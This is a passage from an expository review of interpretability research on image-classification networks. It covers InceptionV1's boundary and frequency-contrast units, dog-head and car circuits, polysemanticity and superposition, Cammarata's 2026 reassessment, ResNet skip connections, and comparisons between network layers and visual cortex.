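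Most of these later units ignore polarity, meaning which side has the fine detail. Unit 345 of mixed3b, for example, detects vertical boundaries. It has positive weights, arranged along a vertical line, from both detectors with the fine detail on the left and detectors with it on the right. Like the complex Gabor units, it forms a union over cases. In the example above, a detector and its mirror image give 2 and 0 for one arrangement and 0 and 2 for the other, so their sum is 2 for either arrangement and 0 for uniform texture.

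Unit 345 also receives input from edge detectors, colour-contrast detectors and detectors for the ends of lines. Each of these cues can fail where another works. A brown bird in front of a brown hedge may produce hardly any edge in brightness or colour, but if the hedge is out of focus, the contrast in frequency is strong. If both are in focus, twigs that stop at the bird's outline are still evidence that something is in front of them. A zebra's stripes produce strong edges where no object ends. A unit that adds up several cues is less likely than one that depends on edges alone to miss the bird's outline or respond to a stripe.

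The detectors can also provide evidence against a boundary. They connect to some later units with strong negative weights in places where the object should continue, so a change in frequency there reduces the later unit's response. Schubert and colleagues found such weights in a unit that detects double boundaries.

Gorton found that unit 376, one of Schubert and colleagues' examples of a boundary unit, responds more strongly when there is fur on one side of the boundary. The sparse autoencoder appeared to split the unit into two features with the same orientation, one for boundaries in general and one for the edges of furry things. If the split is right, even a unit with a clear function can combine a general feature with a specialized one.

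Computer vision engineers had already designed a similar detector. In *Learning to detect natural image boundaries* (2004), Martin, Fowlkes and Malik measured local changes in brightness, colour and texture. Using images in which people had marked the boundaries, they trained a classifier to combine these measurements into the probability of a boundary at each position and orientation. The combined detector performed significantly better than earlier methods. InceptionV1 was trained on photographs labelled only with the names of the objects in them, but it also learned to combine similar cues.

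### Other networks and an earlier discovery

Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In each network the units form a family that covers all orientations and lies between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the layers, as in InceptionV1. The agreement in depth is less precise than these figures suggest, at least for AlexNet, which has only eight main layers, so moving the family by one layer would change its position by more than a tenth of the network. The agreement in construction is better evidence, because the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3 also separate into a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor with nearly opposite maps. The evidence for curve detectors is more limited, since researchers compared them between networks using only optimized images.

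Low-frequency detectors seem to be basic features in other networks too. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) scored 10,000 features of a ResNet50 for complexity, and detectors for colours, lines and blurred backgrounds were among the simplest.

All these networks learned from photographs, which often show a sharp subject against a blurred background. This could explain why they have these units in common. Schubert and colleagues found a few candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, so pictures of single objects may not be necessary. But they acknowledge that an artificial collection of images might not produce such units.

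Two vision scientists at the University of Washington, Entezari and Bair, described these units before the OpenAI team did. In *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* (2019), they reported finding them in AlexNet and called them blur-contrast boundary units. They started from a report that some cells in area V4 of macaque monkeys respond more to blurred shapes than to sharp ones, and gave the network the same kind of test, using 362 versions of simple shapes at seven levels of blur. In the second layer, 28 of the 256 units responded more on average to moderately blurred shapes than to sharp or extremely blurred ones.

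Only a few of these 28 were blur-contrast boundary units. Blurring a whole shape increases the input from one half of such a unit's receptive field and decreases it from the other, so the test can easily miss it. Entezari and Bair therefore searched about 36 million image patches for the ten that excited each unit most and the ten that suppressed it most. They estimated that 36 units (14 per cent of the layer) respond mainly to boundaries between sharp and blurred areas, and that another 16 do so as a secondary preference. These numbers depend on how they judged the patches by eye. In the unit they describe most fully, the most suppressive patches had the opposite arrangement to the most exciting ones, as the weights of +1 and −1 in the example would produce.

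Entezari and Bair also relate the units to research on "second-order" boundaries, which are marked by a change in texture rather than brightness. Since the 1990s, physiologists had studied cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to such boundaries. So although the fifteen units surprised people who expected edges to lead to shapes, specialists in texture had reason to expect something like them. Entezari and Bair predicted that units for blur contrast might exist in the visual cortex, and some neuroscientists suggested the same to Olah's team. Researchers have since searched for such cells in mice.

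A change in fine detail can also indicate depth, because blur depends on distance. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The researchers extracted 32,000 features with a sparse autoencoder and measured how useful each one was for several tasks. To sort the features most useful for estimating depth, they altered images to remove or preserve particular cues, for example by blurring locally to suppress shadows. The features fell into three groups. One depended on perspective lines, another on shadows, and the third on abrupt changes in fine detail or texture. The fifty features most useful for dividing an image into objects all responded along outlines and formed a separate cluster. These results suggest that frequency contrast is useful for more than finding boundaries, although they show only what a simple read-out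 can learn from the features, not how DINOv2 uses them.

### Missing colour, parted fur and coloured spots

Several other groups of units in the first five layers were missing from the expected sequence of edges and shapes. The black-and-white detectors in mixed3a respond when colour is absent. Nearly all their large weights are negative and come from colour-sensitive units. Such a unit computes roughly

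max(0, b − c₁ − c₂ − c₃ − …)

where each c is the response of one colour-sensitive unit and b is a positive constant. If b is 1 and every colour unit is silent, the result is 1. If any of them gives 1 or more, the result is 0. In logical terms, the unit responds if neither the first colour nor the second nor any other is present. Circuit researchers suggest that this helps the network to recognize greyscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others. Such a unit combines simpler units, but none of them detects a part of what it responds to.

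Fur detectors are closer to the expected kind of composition, but they combine textures instead of edges. Units in mixed3a respond to short stretches of fur, and units in mixed3b combine these to detect hairs pointing in converging directions, as they do where fur parts on an animal's head. The network probably learned these detectors because ImageNet contains many dog breeds. They show that a network can arrange textures as precisely as lines, but they don't show how much texture influences its final answer.

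Colour centre-surround units respond to one colour in the middle of their receptive field and a different colour around it. They appear in conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b. In the visual system of a cat or monkey, centre-surround cells come before oriented cells, but in the network the colour centre-surround units first appear two layers after the oriented Gabor filters. In mixed3b, these simple units occur alongside more sophisticated ones, such as boundary detectors and crude head detectors.

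Searching for features across units has revealed more. In conv2d1, Gorton used an autoencoder to find a detector for gradual changes in brightness. Earlier attempts to classify the unit that contributes most to this detector had failed. The unit also seems to help detect colour contrasts and edges. Entezari and Bair found a unit in AlexNet that often responds most strongly to gradual shading, such as the reflected light on the rounded surface of a vacuum cleaner.

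Circuit researchers sorted the units into families by hand and described many of the families as categories of convenience. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, tested whether an automatic method would produce similar families. The method shows the network each image at sixteen angles, along with the mirror image of each, and learns features that predict the activity of the layer mixed3b for all 32 versions from the original alone. Two features count as similar if rotating or reflecting one makes it close to the other. The resulting clusters largely matched the hand-sorted families and were more distinct than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Gorton judged the match by inspecting the clusters, so it is not an independent measure of how accurate the original families were. But it makes it less likely that the families are only a product of how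 people sorted the units.

### Composition without the expected parts

These findings support the claim that complex features are built from simpler ones, even though researchers had expected a different set of features. A high-low frequency detector combines two textures in a specific arrangement, and a boundary detector combines several high-low frequency detectors with other units. Researchers can read both steps from the weights, which answers the objection that circuit analysis works only on features people could have guessed.

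Every unit after the first layer computes its response from earlier units, so a network could hardly avoid building later features from earlier ones. But in the hierarchical picture, those earlier features should also be edges and the shapes they form. The boundary detectors don't fit this well, because they use evidence that isn't part of the outline in the way an arc is part of a circle. A difference in focus is only a sign that one object ends and another begins. An account that goes straight from edges to shapes leaves out this evidence, and would predict difficulty with photographs in which the background is blurred and similar in colour to the object.

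The importance of this second route is harder to judge. Circuit researchers have suggested that frequency contrast may be the most important cue that boundary detectors combine, but Schubert and colleagues note that some of the strongest weights into these units still come from edge detectors. The count of eight units in twenty measures the size of connections, not their effect on real photographs. Measuring that effect would require removing the fifteen units and testing how much worse the network becomes at finding boundaries, which Schubert and colleagues do not report doing.

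Both routes also start from the filters of the first layer. But a curve detector depends on the direction of each short edge, while the high-frequency factor responds to how much fine detail an area contains, largely regardless of direction.

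## Object parts, whole objects and units with several meanings

Units in the early layers of InceptionV1 detect curves and contrasts in frequency. The claim that one unit detects one nameable thing matters more for the later layers, where a unit might detect a wheel or a dog's head. This claim goes back to Barlow's neuron doctrine, in which each high-level cell stands for about as much as a single word does. Olah and colleagues found units in later layers that fit the claim and traced how the network builds some of them from parts. They also found units that respond to several apparently unrelated things, and these became a major obstacle to circuit analysis.

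### Dogs' heads that face left and right

More than a hundred of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds, so InceptionV1 has many units for dog features. One is unit 409 in layer mixed4b, the dog-head detector that Olah used in his talk to show how ambiguous photographs can be.

Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dogs' heads across four layers. For three layers, the network has two mirror-image pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, the units in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other. At the end, units with positive weights from both pathways respond to a head facing either way.

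Some arithmetic shows what the inhibition achieves. Let L be the evidence for a left-facing head and R the evidence for a right-facing one, and suppose that each pathway fully inhibits the other:

left = max(0, L − R)

right = max(0, R − L)

The final unit adds the two results. The last column of the table gives the response of a cruder detector that adds L and R.

| Image | L | R | Left | Right | Final unit | Cruder detector |
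|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Head facing right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eyes, snout and fur in a jumble | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The cruder detector responds most strongly to the jumble. Olah and colleagues had thought the network could easily learn something like this detector, and were somewhat surprised that training produced separate pathways instead. In the real network, the inhibition is less tidy than in the table. Some connections also bypass both pathways, running from detectors for parts of the head to the later head detectors, so a jumble may still excite those later detectors somewhat.

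The positions of the weights also fit this description. Units that respond to a head together with a neck receive excitation from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. In the final step, the excitatory regions for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts fall at the same point.

Olah also reported that removing the unit for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals that face right. The network therefore depends on this unit when it classifies photographs, which researchers could not have established from the weights alone.

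The circuit is good evidence that InceptionV1 builds objects from parts and takes their arrangement into account. Like the complex Gabor units, it forms a union over cases. But one of the parts is fur, which is a texture, so the circuit does not show that the network assembles a head from shapes alone.

### Windows above wheels

The car circuit is simpler. A unit in layer mixed4c detects cars. Its weights from window detectors are positive at the top of the filter, and its weights from wheel detectors are positive at the bottom. This is very close to the textbook account of an object assembled from its parts. The layout matches an upright car, which is how cars appear in nearly every photograph.

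Olah and colleagues chose both circuits as illustrations and tested them less thoroughly than the curve detectors. They had planned to test their account of the dog-head circuit further by editing its weights.

Olah and colleagues found that in the layer after the car unit, the network spreads the car feature over a number of units, most of which seem to be dog detectors. This contradicts the textbook account, under which one would expect another car detector there, perhaps a more selective one.

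### The cat and car unit

The best-known unit with several meanings is 4e:55, unit 55 of the layer mixed4e. It responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these had something in common and concluded that they did not. The optimized images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtler feature shared by all three.

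A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. A detector for dog heads facing left or right also responds to images that look quite different, but those images show two views of the same thing. Whether a unit is polysemantic therefore depends on what counts as one thing, which a person looking at the images has to judge.

Polysemantic units make weights hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. A positive weight from 4e:55 to a later unit might mean that the later unit uses cats' faces as evidence, or car fronts, or both. The weight might also be useful only for car fronts, with the effect of cats' faces being a side effect that other weights cancel. Even someone who knows every meaning of both units cannot tell from that weight alone which of these is true.

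Olah and colleagues hoped researchers would find a way to "unfold" a network into units with one meaning each, or to train networks without polysemantic units.

### Superposition

Their explanation for the car feature was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each one over several units. For example, suppose each of four units responds to a different dog feature, and a car excites all four at half strength. Two units in the next layer take these responses as input. The first detects the first dog feature, with a weight of 1 from the first of the four units and −1/3 from each of the other three. The second detects the car, with a weight of 1 from all four units and a bias of −1.

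| Image | Responses of the four units | Dog reader | Car reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dog feature | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second dog feature | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both dog features | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

The four units represent five features, and later units can tell which feature is present as long as there is only one. If two dog features occur together, the later unit that detects cars responds even though no car is present. The scheme therefore works best for features that rarely appear in the same place. A researcher who looked only at the first unit would find that it responds to a dog feature and, half as strongly, to cars.

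Larger layers could gain much more than one extra feature. A layer of n units can have at most n patterns of activity at right angles to one another, so that reading one picks up nothing from the others. If each reading can pick up a little from the others, the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with n.

Olah and colleagues thought that InceptionV1 mixed its features "in some sense" deliberately. The network already had a separate unit for cars and mixed the car feature with others one layer later, presumably to free units for more important tasks, whereas mixed units would have been hard to avoid if it had been unable to tell cars from dogs.

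Superposition would undermine the fourth claim, because some features would have no unit of their own. Olah asked in his talk whether some features might go unnoticed because they are always a small part of many units. Gorton later used sparse autoencoders and found curve orientations of roughly this kind. Many researchers stopped studying units directly and used such autoencoders to look for features spread across many units.

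### Deleting selective units

Before anyone had traced these circuits, researchers disagreed about whether units with a clear preference matter to a network at all. Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They measured how selective each unit is for one class of image as

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the unit's average response to the class that excites it most and μ₂ its average response to all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then switched off individual units and measured the damage to the network's accuracy.

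Deleting highly selective units did no more harm than deleting unselective ones in networks trained on ImageNet or on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 networks, selectivity and importance had a rank correlation of −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a simpler network for handwritten digits, the correlation was close to zero (0.095). In a summary for a general audience, DeepMind (2018) reported that easily interpretable neurons, such as "cat neurons", were no more important than confusing ones.

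That summary is broader than the measurement supports. A curve detector has a clear function but responds to clocks, wheels and bowls, so its class selectivity is low. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a network recognizes cats mainly through a few cat units, but it does not show that understandable units in general are unimportant.

Deleting a unit can also do damage that barely shows in overall accuracy. If accuracy on one of a thousand classes drops from 80 per cent to 30, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) therefore measured each class separately, and found that some units are important for the accuracy of particular classes. Deleting random combinations of units damaged particular classes less, though the difference in overall accuracy was small. This is evidence that single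 units have a special role in these networks and are not just arbitrary mixtures of features.

Two years later Matthew Leavitt and Morcos reviewed the conflicting studies in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). Deleting a selective unit often reduces accuracy for some classes, though not always the class that the unit prefers, and accuracy for other classes can rise to compensate. If several units do the same job, deleting one has little effect. Deletion can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether it needed to learn them. Leavitt and Morcos therefore discouraged selectivity during training, which raised the accuracy of one network by over 2 per cent. A network can evidently classify images well with few units devoted to a single class.

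### Cammarata's reinterpretation

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had co-written *Zoom In* and was by then working at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the paper's conclusions about polysemantic units and superposition. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and the rest of the field misread the evidence. He presents the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

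He attributes the mixtures in InceptionV1's late layers to a design that prevented these layers from learning properly and to weak visualization tools that made them look more muddled than they were. The researchers had found almost no interpretable units in the last layer. Cammarata then retrained the network, keeping its size and training data the same but adding ordinary improvements that designers have since introduced to help deep layers learn. He found 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's units easily interpretable.

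Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The units of smaller networks covered broader categories, whereas under the superposition hypothesis a network that runs out of units should start to combine unrelated things. A small network might have one unit for cars in general, and a larger one separate units for many kinds of car.

The change in the last layer has more than one possible cause, because the original estimate of almost none came from the old network and tools, and Cammarata changed both. The original last layer also has 1,024 units for 1,000 categories, so it is under less pressure than most to share units, although the results from smaller networks partly address this concern. Cammarata was also a judge of which units were interpretable, and he knew what he expected to find.

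Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, describes the new reading of 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a burst of flame, the tapered front of a car and the jets of water from a fireboat all excite the unit, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. According to the report, the older optimized images contained whiskers and fur because ImageNet has so many cats and dogs that the optimization tends to add them. Cammarata's team kept the optimization closer to the activity that real photographs produce, and looked at what suppresses the unit as well as what excites it.

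A shared outline would explain why one unit responds to both cats' faces and cars. It is less obvious how cats' legs fit, and in 2020 Cammarata and his co-authors expressly ruled out a common feature. The experiments used for curve detectors would be a good test of the new reading. If the unit detects Vs, a plain drawing of a V should excite it strongly, and a photograph of a cat should excite it less when the V-shaped outline is removed. The new reading would also support the fourth claim, because the unit would detect one nameable thing, although that thing would be a simple shape instead of an object or a part of one.

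Cammarata also reinterprets the car feature that seemed to spread over dog units. According to Leiphone, his team traced and cut connections in this circuit and concluded that the supposed dog units detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera. Dogs dominated the optimized images because ImageNet contains many more dogs than cars. A car seen from the front excites these units for the same reason a dog's face does, and later layers pass the signal to separate circuits for cars and dogs.

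The two explanations differ on what later layers do with the mixed units. If the network stores the car feature in superposition, some later unit should recover it from the combination, as the car reader does in the four-unit example. Cammarata reports that "nothing reads that combination". He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second. His first claim is a strong objection to the original example because researchers can check it in the weights, but it does not rule out superposition elsewhere.

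### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a unit that detects one thing starts to respond to something related, then to something related to that. In an example from Leiphone, a unit first responds to the yellow flowers of a rapeseed field. From there, one branch leads to other yellow things, another to round things, and a third to dogs in fields and finally to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli might think the network had combined them at random.

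Two things can share a unit under superposition simply because they rarely occur together, whereas under recursive generalization they share it because a series of reasonable steps connects them. The difference matters when reading the weights, because related meanings often have similar effects later in the network and unrelated ones do not.

However, an imaginative person can find a chain of resemblances between almost any two things. Cammarata partly addresses this problem by watching units develop during training. He retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, followed the units he found hardest to interpret, and saw them begin to respond to things similar to those they already responded to. A stricter test would pair things at random, as a control, and check whether observers who do not know which pairs are real find chains for the random ones just as easily.

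Leiphone also describes a test on mixed3b, the layer with the curve detectors. Cammarata cut it from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten units remained interpretable, although such severe crowding ought to force unrelated features together. Each unit covered a wider range of features instead. One responded to curves and rings, combining the functions of the ten original curve detectors. Two others responded to various kinds of circles.

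This result is weaker evidence against superposition than it appears. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that small networks pack features together when they are rare, and tend to drop the less important ones when they are common. Curves of some kind appear in most photographs, but any one kind of animal or vehicle appears in few. An equally crowded late layer would be a harder test for Cammarata's hypothesis.

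### Replies and tests with people

The essay drew praise and criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes several sceptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he also thought that Cammarata used the word "readable" too loosely. These criticisms are about interpretability in general, not the reading of any particular vision unit. Cammarata acknowledged that it is still an open question how much combinations of units matter.

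Work on language models partly supports the hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most units of one model have a single dominant role, though some are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports that larger models need more active units for each word or word fragment, though these make up a smaller share of all their units.

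The most relevant evidence for vision models comes from a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which tested people who had no stake in the answer. It found that the units of newer networks were no easier to understand than InceptionV1's, whereas Cammarata expects modern designs to be clearer. Weak visualization tools can't fully explain the disagreement, because participants did no better on the newer networks when they saw real photographs. But the networks in that study differed in size, training data and design, whereas Cammarata changed the design and kept size and training data fixed.

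*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared single units with dictionary features in two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. Dictionary features are patterns of activity across many units, found by methods such as sparse autoencoders. Three online experiments with 481 participants tested whether people could recognize what the most activating images for a unit or feature had in common, and then find the same pattern in new images. People consistently understood the dictionary features better than the units. The advantage grew in deeper layers, where circuit researchers had found most of their polysemantic units.

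Both networks date from 2014 and 2015, so the experiments do not test Cammarata's retrained network, but one result still counts against his explanation. ResNet50 has shortcut connections that carry signals past some layers, an improvement designed to help deep networks learn, and VGG16 has none. If such improvements gave each feature its own unit, ResNet50's dictionary features should match its single units more closely than VGG16's do. Colin and colleagues found the opposite. ResNet50 was easier to understand than VGG16 only when they compared dictionary features instead of single units. The two networks differ in other ways too, so the shortcuts may not explain this result.

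Dictionary features may not be the parts from which the network computes, because a pattern can look coherent to people even if no later unit uses it. Leiphone reports that in Cammarata's analysis of mixed3b, autoencoder features responded to several times as broad a range of images as the original units did. This is compatible with the result from Colin and colleagues, who used the images that excite a feature most. A feature may respond most strongly to images with a clear theme and still respond weakly to many others.

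## Whether complexity rises layer by layer

The fifth claim of the hierarchical picture is that each layer of a network builds more complex features out of those in the layer before. If so, a unit's layer should indicate how complex its feature is. This is a fair rough guide for InceptionV1, where the first layer consists of edge filters and colour contrasts, and detailed detectors for dogs' heads appear much later. But a single layer can contain features of very different complexity.

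### Simple and complex units side by side

Layer mixed3b contains both simple colour centre-surround units and crude head detectors. Other units in the layer are intermediate in complexity. They seem to be developing into detectors for animals' body parts but still respond to many other things.

The network's design probably accounts for some of this mixture. In a mixed layer, units in the 1 by 1 branch respond to no larger an area of the image than the units below them, while those in the parallel 5 by 5 branch respond to a much larger one. Each layer also takes its input only from the one directly below, so any colour information that a later layer uses has to pass through every layer in between. Some of the simple units in mixed3b may be passing it on.

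In the next layer, mixed4a, the OpenAI researchers found the first units that respond to three-dimensional shapes. One of them, 4a:406, seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle, so the researchers concluded that it detects a tilted circle. They acknowledged that describing such a unit is partly a matter of judgement, because it can be described as detecting an abstract shape, such as a curve, or part of an object, such as the rim of a cup. How much more complex this unit is than the curve detectors one layer below is also a matter of judgement, since there is no agreed measure of complexity.

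### Skip connections and deleted layers

Many later networks do not form a strict chain. Residual networks, or ResNets, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2015, consist of blocks of a few layers each. A skip connection carries a block's input past the block and adds it to the block's output. If y₀ is the input to the first block, and f₁ and f₂ are the calculations inside the first two blocks, then

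y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁) = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

The second block therefore receives the original input as well as the first block's result, and passes both on. A signal can go through both blocks, either one alone, or neither, which makes four paths. Each further block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks have 2ⁿ paths of varying lengths.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested how much a trained network depends on each step. They removed single layers from VGG, a plain chain of 15 layers, and single blocks from a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, both trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Removing any one layer reduced VGG's accuracy to chance, while removing a single block from the ResNet made no noticeable difference, except for a modest loss at the few blocks that reduce the image's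 resolution. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

When they removed ten of the 54 blocks at random, the error rose from about 6 per cent to around 20 per cent. Swapping blocks also increased the error gradually, although it put some late steps before early ones. If each block needed the finished features of the one before, either change should have ruined the network.

Veit and colleagues compare the network to an ensemble, a group of separate networks that vote on the answer. Deleting blocks mainly destroys long paths. If d of n blocks are gone, the share of paths through x blocks that survives is C(n − d, x) / C(n, x), where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. For ten deletions out of 54 this gives:

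| Blocks on the path | Paths that survive |
|---|---|
| 5 | 34% |
| 17 | 1.5% |
| 27 | 0.04% |

Training also depends mostly on the short paths. Veit and colleagues measured the training signal that reaches the first layer along paths of each length, and found that almost all of it comes through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45 per cent of all paths. They then trained a new network using a random 23 of its 54 blocks at each step, so that it learned mainly through short paths. Its error was 5.96 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent for ordinary training, and the difference was not statistically significant.

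*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) supports this reading with a different experiment, in which a network of only 14 layers, with ten parallel calculations in each block, had an error of 6.42 per cent. Two versions of the 110-layer ResNet with the same number of weights had errors of 6.37 and 6.61 per cent. But *Wider or Deeper* (2016) argues that the number of sub-networks grows linearly, not exponentially. Researchers are still working on the mathematics of the ensemble view, most recently in *On residual network depth* (2025).

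### Refining one estimate

The comparison with an ensemble does not explain how a block can still work after the blocks before it have changed. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that most blocks refine existing features instead of creating new ones. A ResNet has a few stages, and the image's resolution and the number of units change only between them. In their account, the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, the remaining blocks improve it, and each unit keeps its meaning throughout the stage. If one block is missing, the next can still use its input, which is a less accurate version of what it expects.

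They express this as a condition on averages:

E[aᵢᵏ − Aᵢ] = 0

Here aᵢᵏ is the response of unit i after block k, Aᵢ is the value the stage is converging on, and E is the average over images. They checked the equation on a 50-layer ResNet with 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In the first three stages the average error stayed close to zero, and its spread shrank from block to block. The fourth stage fitted less well, because its blocks seemed to underestimate the final values. The shrinking spread is not very strong evidence, since each block adds to a running total, which usually gets closer to its final value as fewer additions remain.

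Visualizations by Brian Chu and colleagues, which Greff and colleagues reproduce, show refinement more directly. In the first block of one stage, six of the nine image patches that most excited one filter showed reflections on shiny surfaces, and the other three showed lamps or other light sources. Two blocks later, eight of the nine showed reflections. The filter still responded most strongly to reflections but had become more selective, much as InceptionV1's curve detectors lose their weak response to opposite arcs.

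Greff and colleagues keep the idea of rising complexity but move it from layers to stages. Later experiments suggest that the division is less neat. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) compared the size of each block's contribution with the size of its input in four kinds of ResNet. In two of them, the first few blocks made contributions up to twice the size of their input, and removing the first block made accuracy collapse. Later blocks made small corrections that mainly affected images near the border between correct and incorrect classification. The other two designs have extra convolutional layers between their stages, and no single block in them was as important. A network's design may therefore determine which layers build new features and which refine them.

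In *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2024) optimized one image for a unit's input from the skip connection and another for the block's own contribution, then compared how strongly each image excited the unit's combined output. Some units kept the feature from the skip connection, some replaced it, and others responded to both the old and new features. The blocks that reduce resolution mostly replaced features, as Greff and colleagues would predict, but so did the last block, which does not reduce resolution.

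Many of the units that responded to both an earlier and a later feature combined a small version of a pattern with a larger one. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025), Longon found such units in four blocks, and in two of these they made up about 18 per cent of the total. Disabling them hurt the recognition of enlarged images only slightly more than disabling random units did, but the result suggests that skip connections help the network respond to a pattern at either size by letting it combine an earlier feature directly with a later one, which a strict chain of layers cannot do.

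### Matching layers to areas of the cortex

Neuroscientists have looked for the same progression in the brain by comparing network layers with areas of the ventral stream, the pathway from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where cells respond to objects. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while macaques viewed 5,760 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds. They ran the same images through a four-layer network that they had optimized to recognize objects, without using brain data. For each site, they fitted a weighted sum of a layer's units to the site's responses to some of the images, then tested its predictions on the others.

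Each successive layer predicted IT better than the one before. The top layer accounted for 48.5 per cent of the variation that a model could explain, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. The middle layers predicted V4 well. A hypothetical model given every object's category predicted IT less well than the network did, so the match did not come only from both systems separating categories such as cars and faces.

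In *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Güçlü and van Gerven (2014) found a similar order in one volunteer. They used brain scans taken while the volunteer looked at photographs, and assigned each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, to whichever of a network's eight layers best predicted its response. The average layer was 1.8 for V1, 2.3 for V2, 3.0 for V4 and 4.9 for the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects. These averages come from only 13 per cent of the voxels, because no layer predicted the rest better than chance. The predictions were also less accurate for the later areas. A more recent study of macaques, *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, again found that earlier layers best fit V4 and later ones IT.

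The order is less clear in other networks. Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, predicted the activity of network units from brain scans and vice versa, and measured how consistently later layers matched later brain areas. A score of 1 means the order matches perfectly. Predicting one person's brain activity from another's gave 0.59.

| Network | Score | Accuracy on ImageNet |
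|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.42 | 57% |
| InceptionV1 | 0.27 | 70% |
| ResNet-152-v2 | 0.14 | 78% |

Among the 29 networks, the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.73). In InceptionV1, most layers contained both units that matched early areas and units that matched late ones, which fits the mixture that circuit researchers found in mixed3b. In ResNets, the best-matching area moved back and forth between V1 and V3, perhaps because skip connections carry early features into late layers. When Nonaka and colleagues added branches or skip connections to AlexNet, its score dropped slightly. An ordered match is therefore typical of plain chains such as AlexNet, and a network can recognize objects better without one.

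### Why a good fit does not establish the order

Even where network layers match brain areas in order, the match shows that the two systems represent similar things, not that they compute them in the same sequence. Suppose a brain computed edges in one area and faces in another, each directly from the image. An early network layer would still best predict the edge area and a late layer the face area, although neither area depended on the other. The real cortex also has parallel pathways, so this is not far-fetched.

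Regression is also flexible enough to make different systems look alike. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that all the architectures it tested predicted each brain region equally well after training and fitting. Such a fit may use only a fraction of the network. Nonaka and colleagues predicted each voxel from the 500 units most correlated with it, and most of a network's units contributed to no prediction. Whether later layers match later brain areas also depends on the training task. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* found that the layer that best predicted V4 usually came after the one that best predicted V1, but that the same layer was best for both when the network had learned to find edges or solve jigsaws.

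A layer also scores higher in a regression for predicting whatever varies most in a brain area's responses, whether or not the brain uses it to recognize anything. If 90 per cent of the variation reflects local contrast and 10 per cent reflects the object's category, a layer that represents only contrast will fit far better than one that represents only category, even though later areas might rely entirely on the category signal.

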